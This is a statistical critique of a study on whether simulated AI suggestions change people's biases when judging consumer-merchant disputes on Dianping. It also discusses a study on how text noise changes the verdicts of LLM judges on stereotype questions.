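The researchers also checked whether people working alone favoured either party in the original cases. These participants leaned slightly toward merchants, but the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

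### Advice from a simulated AI

The assisted group saw a suggestion beside every dispute. Li and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves because language models differ in output quality, and the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of advice that people believe comes from an AI.

Three of the researchers reviewed the reasons voters gave in each original dispute. They kept the reasons that were logical, referred to the details of the case and avoided emotional language, then combined them with the voters' verdict to form a suggestion. Half of the suggestions favoured the consumer and half favoured the merchant.

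The suggested verdict was the same in every version of a dispute. The reasons were presented in one of three styles, chosen at random: support for the favoured party, criticism of the other party, or both. In the bakery dispute, one reason in the merchant's favour was that separate bills can save customers money if every order gets a discount, and one reason against the merchant was that the pricing lacked transparency.

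### Cue effects with and without suggestions

The table shows paired tests comparing altered cases with the originals within each group. Positive values of *t* and *d_z* indicate shifts toward the merchant.

| Cue | Alone: *t* | p | *d_z* | With suggestions: *t* | p | *d_z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted rule | 2.284 | 0.025 | 0.237 | 5.077 | <0.001 | 0.521 |
| Empty link | 1.897 | 0.061 | 0.194 | 3.080 | 0.003 | 0.309 |
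| Threat | 4.375 | <0.001 | 0.461 | 2.015 | 0.047 | 0.205 |
| Compensation | 3.759 | <0.001 | 0.380 | 3.718 | 0.001 | 0.358 |
| Technical language | 2.357 | 0.021 | 0.243 | 1.233 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| Majority opinion | 1.893 | 0.061 | 0.192 | 1.032 | 0.305 | 0.104 |
| Order of statements | 1.966 | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.486 | 0.629 | 0.054 |
| Tone | 1.215 | 0.228 | 0.130 | 1.187 | 0.238 | 0.119 |
| Comparison | 0.377 | 0.707 | 0.039 | 1.577 | 0.118 | 0.160 |
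| Length | 2.601 | 0.011 | 0.268 | 2.473 | 0.012 | 0.248 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, which differs from the main text in a few places. The main text gives *t* = 4.375 for threats without suggestions, quoted rules with suggestions, and empty links with suggestions, but the appendix gives that value only for threats. The appendix's figures are also more consistent, since *d_z* should equal *t* divided by the square root of the number of pairs. For quoted rules with suggestions, which had 95 pairs, the appendix's *t* of 5.077 gives the reported *d_z* of 0.521, whereas 4.375 would give 0.449. The main text also gives a *d_z* of 0.257 for length with suggestions, while the appendix gives 0.248.

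Quoted rules, threats, compensation, technical language and length each had a significant effect on people working alone. Compensation raised the share of "support the merchant" answers by 15.5 percentage points, threats by 11.2 and quoted rules by 9.3. According to Li and colleagues, these three cues helped the merchant no matter which party used them. For example, merchants gained support when they threatened the customer as well as when the customer threatened them. Extra length in the customer's review also helped the merchant. The researchers report these results by party as percentages, without significance tests.

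With suggestions, five cues again had a significant effect, but empty links were now among them and technical language was not. The *d_z* for quoted rules more than doubled, while the one for threats fell by more than half. The average shift for quoted rules grew by only about two thirds, so part of the increase in its *d_z* reflects shifts that varied less from case to case. The shifts varied less with suggestions for all ten cues.

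All 20 shifts were toward the merchant, including those that were not significant. They are weaker evidence of a general tendency than 20 independent results would be, because all ten tests within each group use the same judgments of the original cases. If those judgments happened to be unusually favourable to consumers, every cue would appear to help merchants.

Li and colleagues also divided the results for people working alone by age and gender. Threats significantly affected both younger and older participants, and both men and women. Quoted rules significantly affected women (*d_z* = 0.518) but not men (0.152), while compensation significantly affected men (0.411) but not women (0.174). The researchers suggest that women pay more attention to risk and social norms, and men to authority and expertise. That is a lot to infer from a group of 25 people. Also, a significant result for one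 gender and a non-significant result for the other do not establish that the genders differ. That would need a direct test of the difference.

### Which biases the researchers say changed

Li and colleagues assessed the suggestions by comparing the two groups' judgments of the same altered cases. In this table, a positive *t* means that people with suggestions favoured the consumer more than people without them.

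| Cue | Researchers' description of the change | *t* | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Alleviated | 2.520 | 0.014 |
| Compensation | Alleviated | 1.626 | 0.107 |
| Technical language | Alleviated | 0.663 | 0.509 |
| Length | Alleviated | 1.022 | 0.309 |
| Quoted rule | Amplified | −0.523 | 0.602 |
| Empty link | Newly introduced | 0.106 | 0.916 |

The only significant difference is for threats, where people with suggestions chose one of the two pro-consumer answers 12.1 percentage points more often than people without them. These tests compare verdicts, not cue effects, so they don't show whether the biases changed.

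The researchers say suggestions amplified the bias from quoted rules, because support for the merchant was 8.3 points higher with suggestions and the share of neutral answers was 8.5 points lower. Fewer neutral answers don't necessarily mean more bias, however. They call the bias from empty links new because it was significant only in the assisted group, but it narrowly missed significance without suggestions (p = 0.061).

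In their summary, they count four biases as alleviated and one as eliminated. They do not name the eliminated one, but it must be the bias from technical language, the only one that was significant without suggestions but not with them. They also list it among the four alleviated biases, so they seem to have counted it twice.

The style of the reasons may have mattered too. Li and colleagues compared original and altered cases separately for each style. When the reasons were criticisms of the party the suggestion did not support, the two pro-consumer answers were 9.5 points more common in the altered cases, and "support the merchant" was 9.1 points less common. They found no significant shift with reasons in favour of a party or with mixed reasons. In interviews, participants said that criticism exposed logical problems directly and made them consider the other side, whereas supportive reasons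 often repeated what they already thought.

This explanation is incomplete. The suggestions supported merchants in half of the disputes, so the criticism was aimed at consumers as often as at merchants. It is unclear why criticising consumers would increase support for them, and the researchers do not report the two kinds of criticism separately. The statistics are also inconsistent, because the reported *t* of −2.736 with 94 pairs implies a *d_z* of about −0.28, not the reported −0.514. The result is worth testing again but is too uncertain to guide the design of a moderation tool.

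### How participants explained their judgments

The researchers interviewed 15 participants for about half an hour each, seven who had worked alone and eight who had received suggestions. The interviews help explain why the same cue could have different effects for merchants and consumers. One participant regarded a merchant's threat as normal or official, but thought a consumer who made a threat was expressing emotion and could not back it up. Others saw technical language from merchants as a credible explanation, but thought consumers used it to show knowledge they probably did not have. Long replies from merchants seemed detailed, while long reviews from consumers seemed emotional or exaggerated.

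Several participants who received suggestions described them as a useful reminder of what the dispute was about. One said the list of conflict points let them compare the logic of the two statements without being swayed by professional terms. Another said the reasons drew their attention to threatening language and reminded them to judge without emotion.

But some participants also took the suggestions as proof that the facts had been checked. One found the merchant's claim more trustworthy because "Since AI has cited rules, it indicates that they are reliable." Another said about citations, "given the verification by AI, I perceive them as more trustworthy", and added that a link that did not open might still work on another platform.

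No such verification had taken place. The researchers had based the suggestions on the reasons voters gave in the original disputes, before adding any rule or link. Some original disputes already contained rules or links, which participants may have had in mind, but writing the suggestions did not involve checking those either. Li and colleagues call it a "legitimizing" effect when people treat the advice as a completed check and feel less need to examine the case again.

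The interviews make this explanation plausible, especially for quoted rules and empty links, but they involved only eight people, who were looking back on their decisions. The experiment did not measure whether participants believed that an AI had checked a claim, or whether those who did were more influenced by the cue. Not all participants trusted the suggestions, either. One said that AI merely collects material from the internet and sometimes makes things up.

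The researchers propose marking unchecked claims in AI advice as "to be verified", showing where evidence comes from, and indicating uncertainty. To counter bias toward merchants, they suggest replacing "consumer" and "merchant" with neutral labels and showing summaries of the dispute with and without the cue. They did not test any of these measures.

### Limits and funding

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one kind of dispute on one platform, and that all their participants were from China. Workplace or medical disputes can involve several rounds of discussion and less visible differences in power, and people in other countries may respond differently to the same cues. The researchers also did not measure how much participants knew about AI, although in the interviews this knowledge seemed to affect how much they trusted it.

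Li and colleagues also regard the simulated AI as a limitation and suggest repeating the experiment with real language models. Real models vary in tone and accuracy, and their output can include made-up facts and change with small differences in the prompt. An authoritative style might strengthen reviewers' biases, and inconsistent answers might make reviewers trust the advice less.

Meituan funded the research together with the National Natural Science Foundation of China, and some of the authors work for the company. Meituan also has a stake in Dianping, the platform under study, whose general manager is a Meituan vice-president, according to 财经网's *大众点评“必吃榜”十周年成绩单* (2026), a Chinese news report on Dianping's restaurant rankings. A company that settles disputes through its users could benefit from evidence that AI suggestions make their judgments fairer. However, some results are unflattering,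 including a bias toward merchants in both groups and two biases that the researchers say AI made worse. Li and colleagues disclose the funding in their acknowledgements but do not discuss it among the study's limitations.

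## Does that experiment show that AI changed the bias?

Li and colleagues' results do not establish that AI suggestions changed any of the ten biases. They provide some evidence that suggestions weakened the effect of threats, but very little that suggestions strengthened the effect of quoted rules or created a bias from empty links. Claiming that AI "alleviates" or "amplifies" a bias requires comparing a cue's effect in the group with AI suggestions to its effect in the group without them, and none of the researchers' tests does that.

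### When only one of two results is significant

The claims that AI introduced a bias from empty links and eliminated one from technical language are based on each cue having a significant effect in only one of the two groups.

This reasoning is a well-known mistake. A p-value depends on how much the data vary and how many observations there are, as well as on the size of the effect. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, point out that even a large change in significance can correspond to a small, non-significant change in the effect. In a later blog post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a result with p = 0.2, which most researchers would ignore, to one with p = 0.005, which they would call very strong. The first effect is 1.28 standard errors from zero and the second is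 2.81, a difference of 1.53. But the standard error of that difference is √2 times the standard error of either estimate, so the two results are only 1.1 standard errors apart, and two runs of the same experiment could easily produce both.

Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, worked out how often this happens. They were prompted by a trial of an anti-ageing cream, in which wrinkles improved significantly with the cream (p = 0.013) but not with a placebo (p = 0.11). The media reported that the cream worked, although the difference between the two groups was not significant. If a treatment makes no difference and each group has a probability *P* of showing a significant change, then

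probability that exactly one group shows a significant change = 2*P*(1 − *P*)

This reaches a maximum of 50% when *P* is one half. A valid test would give a false positive only 5% of the time.

Suppose a cue in the Dianping experiment produced the same modest bias in both groups, with a *d_z* of 0.25. With about 95 pairs, each group would have roughly a two-thirds chance of a significant result. The formula then gives a 44% chance that the bias would be significant in only one group, even if suggestions had no influence on it. In the experiment, the bias was significant in only one group for two of the ten cues, which could easily happen by chance.

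The mistake is common even in leading journals. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 neuroscience articles and found 157 that needed to compare two effects. Of these, 78 tested the difference directly and 79 compared significance levels at least once. In about a third of those 79, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the correct test would have supported the claim anyway. A difference may therefore exist even when the argument for it is faulty, so the next step is to look at the direct comparisons.

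### The direct comparison of the two groups

The paper's appendix compares the two groups' judgments directly in 11 tests, one for the original disputes and one for each cue. Only the test for threats is significant (p = 0.014); the test for quoted rules has a p-value of 0.602.

Even the result for threats is weaker evidence because it is one of 11. If suggestions had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.014 or lower would be 14%. The result does not meet the Bonferroni threshold, which divides the usual 0.05 by the number of tests to give about 0.0045. It also fails a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. A correction is needed because the researchers did not predict a change for threats in particular, but asked the open question of whether suggestions would amplify or mitigate biases.

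These tests also leave out the original cases. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe the same problem in experiments that measure two groups before and after a treatment but compare only the later scores. The groups may have differed slightly from the start, and that difference then counts as part of the treatment's effect.

Here the correction matters most for quoted rules. Multiplying each *d_z* in the appendix by its standard deviation gives the average difference between the groups. With suggestions, judgments were 0.05 points more favourable to merchants in the disputes with a quoted rule, but they were also 0.03 points more favourable in the original disputes. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves an amplification of about 0.01 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.12.

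For threats, subtracting the difference in the original disputes makes the change slightly larger. People with suggestions were 0.24 points more favourable to consumers in the altered disputes and 0.03 points less favourable to them in the originals. The bias toward merchants was therefore about 0.27 points smaller with suggestions, again with a standard error of roughly 0.12 (p ≈ 0.025 before correcting for multiple tests). This is the paper's best evidence that suggestions changed a bias, but it would not be statistically significant after correcting for ten cues.

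### The size of each shift

The tests within each group give another estimate of the same changes. Again, *d_z* multiplied by the standard deviation gives the average shift toward merchants, and dividing that shift by *t* gives its standard error. The change in the table is the shift with suggestions minus the shift without them (the difference in differences). Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. All changes are calculated from unrounded shifts.

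| Cue | Shift alone | Shift with suggestions | Change | Standard error of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted rule | 0.28 | 0.46 | +0.18 | 0.15 |
| Empty link | 0.26 | 0.30 | +0.04 | 0.17 |
| Threat | 0.52 | 0.22 | −0.30 | 0.16 |
| Compensation | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| Technical language | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.14 | 0.15 |
| Majority opinion | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.14 | 0.16 |
| Order of statements | 0.29 | 0.06 | −0.23 | 0.19 |
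| Tone | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Comparison | 0.05 | 0.16 | +0.11 | 0.18 |
| Length | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.17 |

A change has to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the 0.05 level. None of the ten changes is that large, though the one for threats comes close (p ≈ 0.06).

The "new" bias from empty links was almost as large without suggestions (0.26 points) as with them (0.30). The variation in the paired differences changed more, with a standard deviation of 1.35 for people working alone and 0.97 for people with suggestions. If people with suggestions had shifted by only 0.26 points, the result would still have been significant, with *t* at about 2.6, compared with 1.9 for people working alone. The result for people working alone was so close to the threshold that a shift of 0.30 points, with the same variation, would also have been just significant, with *t* at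 about 2.2.

Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, illustrate the same effect with simulated data. Two groups of 20 have the same average change, but only the group with less variable results has a significant change. In the Dianping experiment, a likely reason for the lower variation is that the original and altered versions of a dispute came with the same suggested verdict. If people give that verdict some weight, two people who judge the same dispute will tend to agree more, whether or not the cue influences them.

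For quoted rules, the measured bias rose from 0.28 to 0.46, but the 95% confidence interval for the change (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −0.12 to +0.48. Suggestions could therefore have reduced the bias by almost half or more than doubled it.

For threats, the estimate is −0.30, with an interval from about −0.61 to +0.01. The data fit a large reduction well but not a large increase. The comparison between groups gave a similar estimate of −0.27, but the two estimates use many of the same judgments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments.

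The claim that AI alleviates most biases could still be true on average, even if no single change is significant. Seven of the ten shifts were smaller with suggestions, and the average shift fell from 0.29 to 0.22. But seven or more of ten changes would go the same way about a third of the time by chance. The ten changes also share the same original cases, so unusual judgments of those cases would move all ten together. The comparison of the original cases has a standard error of about 0.08, as large as the average reduction.

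The same calculation weakens the researchers' claims about gender. Quoted rules shifted women's judgments by 0.63 points and men's by 0.19, but the difference of 0.44 has a standard error of about 0.26 (p ≈ 0.09). For compensation, men shifted by 0.37 points more than women, with a standard error of about 0.26 (p ≈ 0.16). Researchers who study sex differences often omit this test. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (2021) found that only 29% of studies that needed to test whether the sexes responded differently to a treatment did so.

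### Uncertainty about the scores

These figures are approximate, partly because Li and colleagues do not say how they scored the answers in their paired tests. Participants chose from five options. For a separate analysis of the original cases, the researchers merged mild and strong support and scored the answers −1, 0 or 1. If some tests used three scores and others used five, their shifts are on different scales.

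The comparison between groups seems to score answers on a three-point scale. In the disputes with compensation, people with suggestions gave pro-consumer answers 6.4 percentage points more often and pro-merchant answers 9.2 points less often. That is a difference of 0.156 on this scale, close to the 0.153 implied by the test.

The tests within groups are harder to reconcile with the published percentages. With suggestions, threats raised strong support for the merchant by 5.4 percentage points and strong support for the consumer by 2.7, and lowered mild support for the merchant by 3.6. Together, these changes shift judgments toward merchants by 0.02 points on a five-point scale, but the test implies a shift of 0.22. For quoted rules with suggestions, the percentages imply a shift of 0.26 and the test implies 0.46. Using three scores instead of five would widen both gaps. The paper does not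 explain the discrepancy. The percentages may cover all judgments, while the tests may cover only disputes for which the group had judged both versions.

The scoring could also help explain why the two estimates for quoted rules, +0.18 and +0.01, differ so much. Merging mild and strong support hides any shift between them, and with suggestions the quoted rule increased strong support for merchants more than mild support. The estimates may also differ because the two kinds of test use different pairs of judgments. Neither estimate is significantly different from zero.

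### Few people and few judgments per case

Each group's 1,750 judgments came from only 25 people. The paired tests treat each dispute as a separate piece of evidence, although the same people's habits affect many disputes. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this inflating the units of analysis, and it makes results look more certain than they are.

In Li and colleagues' analysis of the original cases, the general tendency to favour one party had a standard deviation of 0.31 on the three-point scale across participants working alone. If people in the assisted group differed just as much, the averages of two randomly chosen groups of 25 would typically differ by about 0.09 points only because of who was in them. The comparison between groups includes only a small part of this uncertainty. Including the rest would raise the p-value for threats from 0.014 to about 0.06, before any correction for multiple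 tests.

Comparing each group's altered cases with its own original cases removes most of this problem, because a person who usually favours merchants does so in both. But it does not remove differences in how strongly people respond to a cue. Each participant judged only about six disputes with any given cue. If a few people in one group were especially impressed by quoted rules, their answers could noticeably change that group's average. The standard errors in the table do not account for these differences between people, so they are probably too small. They also do not account for both groups judging the same disputes, and that omission could make them somewhat too large.

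The small number of judgments per version adds another kind of noise. Each original dispute had about two judgments and each altered version often had only one, so the difference between them may reflect little more than a disagreement between two people. Averaging over nearly 100 disputes reduces this noise, but the average cannot show whether a cue had an effect in most disputes or only in a few.

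The researchers' power calculation was for the effect of a cue within one group, not a change in a bias, so it gives little reassurance that the experiment could detect such a change. With a typical standard error of 0.16, a change had to be at least about 0.45 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Only threats and compensation shifted unassisted people's judgments that much. Even if AI had completely removed the bias, the experiment would probably have missed this for seven of the other eight cues, and its chance of detecting it for the eighth, length, was only slightly better than even. The chance of detecting a halving of the average bias was about 15%.

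Low power also affects significant results. Makin and Orban de Xivry explain that only large estimates reach significance in a small sample, so significant effects tend to be overestimated. If suggestions do weaken the influence of threats, the true reduction is probably smaller than 0.27 or 0.30 points.

Pooling merchants and consumers could also hide a change. If AI suggestions made a link more persuasive for whichever party included it, the gains for the two sides would cancel out. The +0.04 figure for empty links is therefore weak evidence about whether AI makes links more persuasive.

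### Which findings survive

The evidence that some cues influence people is much stronger than the evidence that suggestions change this influence. Four of the 20 tests within groups meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025: threats and compensation for people working alone, and quoted rules and compensation for people with suggestions. Compensation may be relevant to which party behaved more reasonably, so the clearest biases come from threats and quoted rules. Both of these results would remain significant at the 0.05 level unless the true standard error were more than twice the published one.

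The experiment is evidence that threats made unassisted people more favourable to merchants, and that quoted rules did the same to people who had AI suggestions. The second result implies that suggestions based on the original dispute do not reliably protect people from the influence of an irrelevant rule. It remains unclear whether such suggestions make people more susceptible to it.

Suggestions may also have made people more consistent. The standard deviation of the paired differences was lower with suggestions for all ten cues, by about a fifth on average. This would be expected if people gave some weight to a shared suggestion. However, the ten comparisons are not independent, because they share the same original cases and the same 50 people, and one group could have contained more like-minded people by chance. People can also become more consistent while a directional bias stays the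 same.

The experiment doesn't support the claims that AI eliminated, amplified or introduced a particular bias, though the suggestions may still have had an effect. With technical language, for example, the shift fell from 0.27 points without suggestions to 0.13 with them, which could be a real halving of the bias. But the confidence interval for the shift with suggestions extends to 0.33, so the bias may not have shrunk at all.

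### A model that tests amplification directly

A mixed-effects model could use every judgment and test the change in a bias in a single step. Such a model estimates average effects while allowing people and cases to differ from the average. Li and colleagues already used one for the original cases. For one cue, an extended version would be

score = β₀ + β₁·AI + β₂·cue + β₃·(AI × cue) + β₄·side + β₅·(AI × side) + person terms + dispute terms + error

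Positive scores favour the merchant. *AI* is 1 for judgments made with suggestions and 0 otherwise. *Cue* is 1 for altered disputes and 0 for originals. *Side* is +1 if the merchant uses the cue, −1 if the consumer does, and 0 for originals.

β₁ is the effect of suggestions on judgments of the original disputes, and β₂ is how far the cue shifts judgments toward merchants, on average, when people work alone. β₃ is the difference in differences, so it indicates amplification if it has the same sign as β₂. β₄ is the advantage the cue gives the party using it, and β₅ is how much suggestions change that advantage. If suggestions made links more persuasive for both parties, β₅ would be positive even if β₃ were zero.

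The person terms should let each participant have a general leaning and a personal response to the cue. They cannot include a personal response to suggestions, because no participant worked both with and without them. The dispute terms can let the cue, the suggestions and their combination have different effects in different disputes, because the disputes appeared in both groups. In *Sarcasm and emoticons*, an experiment on how people interpret short written scenarios, a factor that varied only between participants could likewise have a different effect for each scenario but not for each participant.

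The researchers in that experiment also had to simplify their model because the software could not fit the fullest version. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* explains that allowing effects to vary between people and items tends to reduce false positives but can also make real effects harder to detect. Because dropping these terms can raise the risk of false positives, researchers should decide in advance which to drop first. They should also report β₃ and β₅ with confidence intervals, whether or not they are significant.

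With ten cues, researchers could fit one model to all the data and treat the cues' effects as related. This would pull extreme estimates toward the average for all cues, most strongly where the data are sparse, and so reduce the risk of singling out a cue that stands out by chance. The model would also directly estimate whether suggestions weaken these biases on average, which is closest to what the researchers claim. The answers fall into five ordered categories, so a version of the model for ordered answers would be better still. It would not assume that the step from neutral to mild support is the same size as the step from mild to strong.

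Fitting such a model requires each individual judgment and a code for the participant who made it. Li and colleagues have said they will release the original and altered disputes, which would be enough to repeat the experiment but not to reanalyse it. A repeat would benefit more from extra participants than from extra judgments by each one, because with 25 people per group, chance differences between the people in each group would still make the result uncertain even if every participant judged a thousand disputes.

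## What a change in neutral answers shows

Li and colleagues concluded that AI suggestions amplified the bias from quoted rules, partly because neutral answers had become less common. Fewer neutral answers can mean that people lean more strongly toward one side, but they can also mean that people have become more decisive and now take a side even when they lean only slightly in either direction. Both can happen at once, but greater decisiveness alone is not a directional bias.

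### A hidden lean and two thresholds

A model from the study of perception separates lean from decisiveness. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) describes experiments in which people decide, for example, which of two images has the higher contrast. In the model, the difference they perceive varies randomly from trial to trial. They choose an image only if the difference passes one of two thresholds, and they are undecided if it falls between them.

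For disputes, suppose that each judgment starts from a hidden lean, with positive values favouring the merchant. The leans follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. A reviewer supports the merchant if the lean is above *t*, supports the consumer if it is below −*t*, and otherwise answers "neutral". Then

merchant support = Φ(μ − *t*)

consumer support = Φ(−μ − *t*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*. The table starts from an average lean of 0.2 and changes the thresholds, the lean, or both.

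| | Average lean | Thresholds | Merchant | Neutral | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | ±0.50 | 38.2% | 37.6% | 24.2% |
| More decisive | 0.20 | ±0.25 | 48.0% | 19.4% | 32.6% |
| Stronger lean | 0.45 | ±0.50 | 48.0% | 34.9% | 17.1% |
| Both | 0.45 | ±0.25 | 57.9% | 17.9% | 24.2% |

Merchant support rises from 38.2% to 48.0% both when people become more decisive and when they lean more toward merchants. Consumer support distinguishes the two changes, because it rises by 8.4 points in the first case and falls by 7.1 points in the second.

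Researchers can also run the calculation backwards. If *z*(merchant) and *z*(consumer) are the values at which Φ equals the two observed shares, then

μ = (*z*(merchant) − *z*(consumer)) / 2

*t* = −(*z*(merchant) + *z*(consumer)) / 2

This relies on two assumptions, one of which is that the thresholds are equally far from zero. The shares in the "both" row would also result if the average lean stayed at 0.2, the consumer threshold stayed at −0.5 and the merchant threshold fell from 0.5 to 0. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana call uneven thresholds "decisional bias". We cannot tell uneven thresholds from a stronger lean using only three shares, but either way the merchant now needs less to win.

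The other assumption is that leans are equally spread out in both conditions. Doubling the average lean and the standard deviation has the same effect on the shares as halving the thresholds. Advice could widen the spread by pulling reviewers toward merchants in some disputes and toward consumers in others. This would make neutral answers less common even if nobody had become more willing to act on a slight lean.

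### Neutral answers in the Dianping experiment

The table shows the answers of people with suggestions minus the answers of people without them, in percentage points.

| Disputes | Merchant | Neutral | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a quoted rule | +8.3 | −8.5 | +0.2 |
| With a threat | −6.6 | −5.5 | +12.1 |
| Original | +3.0 | −4.6 | +1.6 |

Li and colleagues do not report the last row, but it follows from their other percentages. Adding a rule made neutral answers 2.0 points more common among people working alone and 1.9 points less common among people with suggestions. Those changes account for 3.9 points of the 8.5-point gap, so the other 4.6 points must have existed before anyone added a rule. The same calculation for threats gives the figure for consumer support. The calculation is valid only if all the percentages cover the same set of answers, which is uncertain because the published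 percentages and tests do not fully agree.

More than half of the drop in neutral answers under quoted rules is therefore not due to the rules. Subtracting the original row leaves a 5.3-point rise in merchant support, a 3.9-point fall in neutral answers and a 1.4-point fall in consumer support. For threats, the same subtraction leaves neutral answers almost unchanged (−0.9 points), while merchant support falls by 9.6 points and consumer support rises by 10.5, which looks like a change in which side the answers favor.

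Turning these differences into leans and thresholds requires the shares themselves, and Li and colleagues publish only changes. They do report an average for people working alone on the original disputes, which implies that merchant support exceeded consumer support by about 16 points. If 20% of those answers were neutral, the model gives these values:

| Disputes | Lean alone | Lean with suggestions | Threshold alone | Threshold with suggestions |
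|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.21 | 0.22 | ±0.26 | ±0.20 |
| With a quoted rule | 0.37 | 0.48 | ±0.30 | ±0.19 |
| With a threat | 0.47 | 0.21 | ±0.23 | ±0.14 |

By this estimate, suggestions hardly changed the lean in the original disputes but made people more decisive in all three kinds of dispute. The effect of a quoted rule on the lean grew by about 0.09, but the standard error is roughly 0.17 even if every judgment counts as independent. The effect of a threat shrank by about 0.27, from 0.26 to almost nothing. Starting from 10% or 30% neutral answers instead of 20% barely alters these two changes. Both changes are consistent with the direct tests of amplification, in which threats were the only cue with much evidence of a change.

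Participants may have been more decisive with suggestions because none of the suggestions was neutral, so anyone who followed one had to take a side. In interviews, participants said the suggestions helped them reach a clear position quickly when they were unsure. In disputes with compensation, however, neutral answers were 2.8 points more common with suggestions than without.

Splitting the results by the suggested verdict would help to test this explanation. If people stop answering neutral because they follow the advice, they should move toward whichever party it supports. If a quoted rule moves them toward merchants even when the advice supports the consumer, the rule has an effect separate from the advice.

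### Following verdicts into and out of neutral

No participant judged two versions of the same dispute, so the Dianping figures show how many people gave each answer but not whose answer would have changed. A language model can judge each version with no memory of the other, so researchers can see whether its verdict on each dispute changes.

In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for judgments about social stereotypes. They combined 42 questions with 91 pairs of names to make 3,822 cases. In one case, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The language model Llama-3.1-8B wrote an answer to each question. Four models then judged whether each answer supported person A, person B or neither.

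The researchers next added five kinds of noise to the answers: typos, informal spelling, missing punctuation and capitals, informal spelling with particles such as "lah" from several varieties of English, and a combination of the first three. They consider an intensity of 0.3 closest to real user text. At that intensity, typos altered 27% of words and the combination altered 47%.

The share of verdicts that changed at this intensity ranged from 0.7% for Gemma-4-12B with missing punctuation to 12.3% for Llama-3.1-8B with combined noise. The table shows the results for typos. The last two columns show the percentage of verdicts that changed in each direction, out of those that could have changed that way given the judge's verdicts on the clean text.

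| Judge | All changed verdicts | Neutral → one side | One side → neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 (1.4%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 (1.6%) | 24 (1.3%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 (5.2%) | 20 (1.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 (11.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Typos made Llama switch from neutral to another answer 120 times as often as they made it switch to neutral. Across the four judges together, changes away from neutral outnumbered changes toward it for every kind and intensity of noise. The cases are not independent, because each question appears 91 times with different names, but the result is not due to a few unusual questions. With combined noise, Llama's changes away from neutral outnumbered changes toward it in 41 of the 42 questions and equaled them in the other.

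The imbalance is much weaker in the more robust judges. With combined noise, GPT-5.4 moved away from neutral 28 times and toward it 38 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of its changes may have nothing to do with noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two other models judged identical comparisons ten times, and the verdicts flipped about 3% of the time for one model and 6–8% for the other. Ryu and colleagues ran the three smaller judges with a setting that removes this random variation, but they do not say that they used it for GPT-5.4.

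### Why base rates matter

The number of verdicts that change from neutral depends on how many were neutral initially. Ryu and colleagues used Llama's answers because about half of them were neutral. Among Gemma's answers, 89% were neutral, while 98% of GPT's took a side. Suppose noise changed the same proportion of neutral and one-sided verdicts. With Gemma's answers, changes away from neutral would be about eight times as common as changes toward it. With GPT's answers, changes toward neutral would be about 49 times as common as changes away from it. Both imbalances would result from the initial share of neutral answers, not from a difference in how noise affects neutral and one-sided verdicts.

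In the balanced set, adjusting for base rates makes less difference. Llama's ratio for typos falls from 120 to just under 100, and Gemma's ratio for combined noise falls from 1.6 (36 changes against 22) to about 1.3.

Base rates also affect comparisons between topics. With combined noise, questions about gender had the fewest changes from neutral to one side, 39 compared with 57 for age. But the judges had given more neutral verdicts on age, so the share that changed was smaller for age (3.7%) than for gender (4.2%). Religion had both the most changes (102) and the largest share (10.2%).

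### Where the neutral verdicts went

A full transition table shows more than the two totals. This one gives Llama's verdicts on the text with combined noise, as percentages of each kind of verdict on the clean text.

| Verdict on clean text | A after noise | Neutral after noise | B after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.6% | 0% | 23.4% |
| Neutral | 1.4% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| B | 4.2% | 0% | 95.8% |

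Most of the verdicts that changed from neutral moved to B, as did nearly a quarter of those that had been for A. Support for B rose from 30% to 39%, support for A slipped from 15% to 14%, and neutral verdicts fell from 55% to 48%. In the threshold model, Llama became more one-sided, with its lean toward B growing from 0.25 to 0.41, and more decisive, with its thresholds narrowing from ±0.78 to ±0.69. This shift may have nothing to do with stereotypes, because B is only the position of a name in the question.

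The change in the number of neutral verdicts can also understate how many verdicts changed. Gemma changed 70 verdicts with combined noise, but its neutral total fell by only 14, because 36 verdicts changed from neutral to A or B and 22 changed from A or B to neutral. The other 12 switched between A and B.

Ryu and colleagues call a change from neutral to one side "fabricated" bias, but they say they measured stability, not correctness. They did not check whether the verdicts on the clean text were right, or whether the newly chosen person was the one a stereotype would target. For topics such as age and disability, the names don't indicate who that would be. They also did not have people check whether the noisy answers kept their meaning.

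A sceptic could therefore argue that noise revealed a lean in the answer that the judge had missed. Ryu and colleagues think this unlikely, because the noise added no relevant content and had more effect at higher intensities and on weaker judges. They suggest instead that a neutral verdict requires understanding the whole answer, while a surviving fragment is enough to support one side. This explanation is plausible but untested. The experiment is good evidence that noisy text makes some small models give non-neutral verdicts more often, and weaker evidence that it makes them report stereotypes that are not there.

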